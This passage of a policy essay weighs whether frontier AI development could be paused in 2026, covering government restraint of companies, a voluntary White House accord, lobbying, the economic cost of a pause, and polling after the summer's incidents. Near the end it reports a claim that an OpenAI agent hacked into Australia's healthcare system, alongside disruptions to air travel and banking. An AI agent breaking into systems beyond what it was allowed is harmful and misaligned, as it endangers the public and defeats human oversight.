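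The stops resemble a factory shutting down a faulty machine more than an agreement to produce less. They show that a frontier company can interrupt some of its most valuable work within weeks and survive. They provide little evidence of whether it could survive a pause of several years, when investors could no longer assume that the next model was only slightly late.

### Waiting for a signal

Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It probably said "lawful" because competitors who agree to produce less may break competition law. The Center for American Progress suggests that important groups may not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility. If so, companies are waiting for governments. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't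 pause". It would be enough for one company or government to move first, but a company that did so would take a much larger risk than a government that only made an offer.

The government has already shown that it can restrain a company. Besides making Anthropic withdraw its best models for weeks, it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. The Center calls this a secret licensing system, although Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a release. These measures limited the release of models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Still, an administration willing to use such powers could also summon the companies to discuss a slowdown.

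On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the firms to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might one day help verify a slowdown, but the accord sets no agreed pace of development for them to check.

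By 30 November Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were again saying that the industry needed to slow down, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. Brockman also backs Leading the Future, a political network that announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025. Mills reports that its affiliates supported candidates in both parties to influence how the government regulates AI. Someone can consistently oppose a patchwork of rules and support a coordinated slowdown. But for outsiders, the network's spending is better evidence of how much regulation its backers would accept than their public statements are.

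Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that political groups favouring AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. The spending may have had more effect before the election, if it persuaded candidates to avoid the subject, but it is hard to measure how many promises candidates chose not to make.

### Is dependence on AI a structural barrier?

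Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls AI investment an engine of American growth and reports that in March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. The companies later increased their planned spending. Even a president terrified of superintelligence would have to contend with this spending, the builders who depend on it, and the pension funds that own the companies' shares.

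The economic loss from a pause is a structural barrier, because it would remain whoever held office. In the formula p = c + qL, it is part of c, the cost of pausing even if nobody cheats. Unlike most structural barriers, it has little to do with rivalry between states. It would exist even if China had no AI industry, and better inspections would not reduce it.

A pause would probably cancel only part of the $650 billion, since people could keep using existing models and companies would still need chips to run them. If it cancelled a quarter, the loss would be about $160 billion, or roughly half a percent of annual American output. By comparison, the American economy shrank by about 2 percent in 2020, when governments closed businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19. Shares could lose much more than $160 billion in value, though, because investors have paid for profits from systems that do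 not exist yet.

A pause that applied to every company would also save them money, because each would stop paying for training runs it needs mainly to keep up with the others. The government could compensate the firms that lost most, or announce the limits early enough for them to change their building plans. If it does nothing, the cost of a pause is likely to grow with each year's investment.

Lobbying counts as a matter of political will, because it only changes how much weight leaders give to the economic loss from a pause. Someone who says the economy makes a pause impossible may mean a cost that any president would face, or only one that this president does not want to ask his supporters to bear. Trump's warning about destroying trillions of dollars of value could refer to either.

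### Did the summer's incidents create will?

Polls from 2026 partly test the idea that a warning event would change minds, and they show no clear rise after the July break-ins in the share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast. That share was 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent in May, according to YouGov (2026). In late September, after the incidents and Amodei's essay, AP-NORC found 64 percent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

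The polls show no sign of a large change, but they can't rule out a small one, because their wording differed and 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Americans had been turning against AI before any of this happened. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55 percent thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April.

Politicians and companies reacted more visibly. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, two companies had suspended some of their training, Amodei had called for pacing, and members of Congress had introduced bills to impose a pause. The incidents contributed to this reaction, as did rapid progress in AI and an upcoming election. Neither the White House nor the Republican-controlled Congress adopted a limit on training.

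This was a weak test by the standards of Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, because the July incidents mainly embarrassed two American companies instead of hurting all the major powers, and no international body had authority over them. The harm since then may have been greater. Hindustan Times reported that Sanders, in his December speech, cited disruptions to air travel and banking and said an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system.

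Congress has still found other AI questions more urgent. The day before the speech, House committee leaders questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia for nearly 12 hours, partly about how AI chips had reached China.
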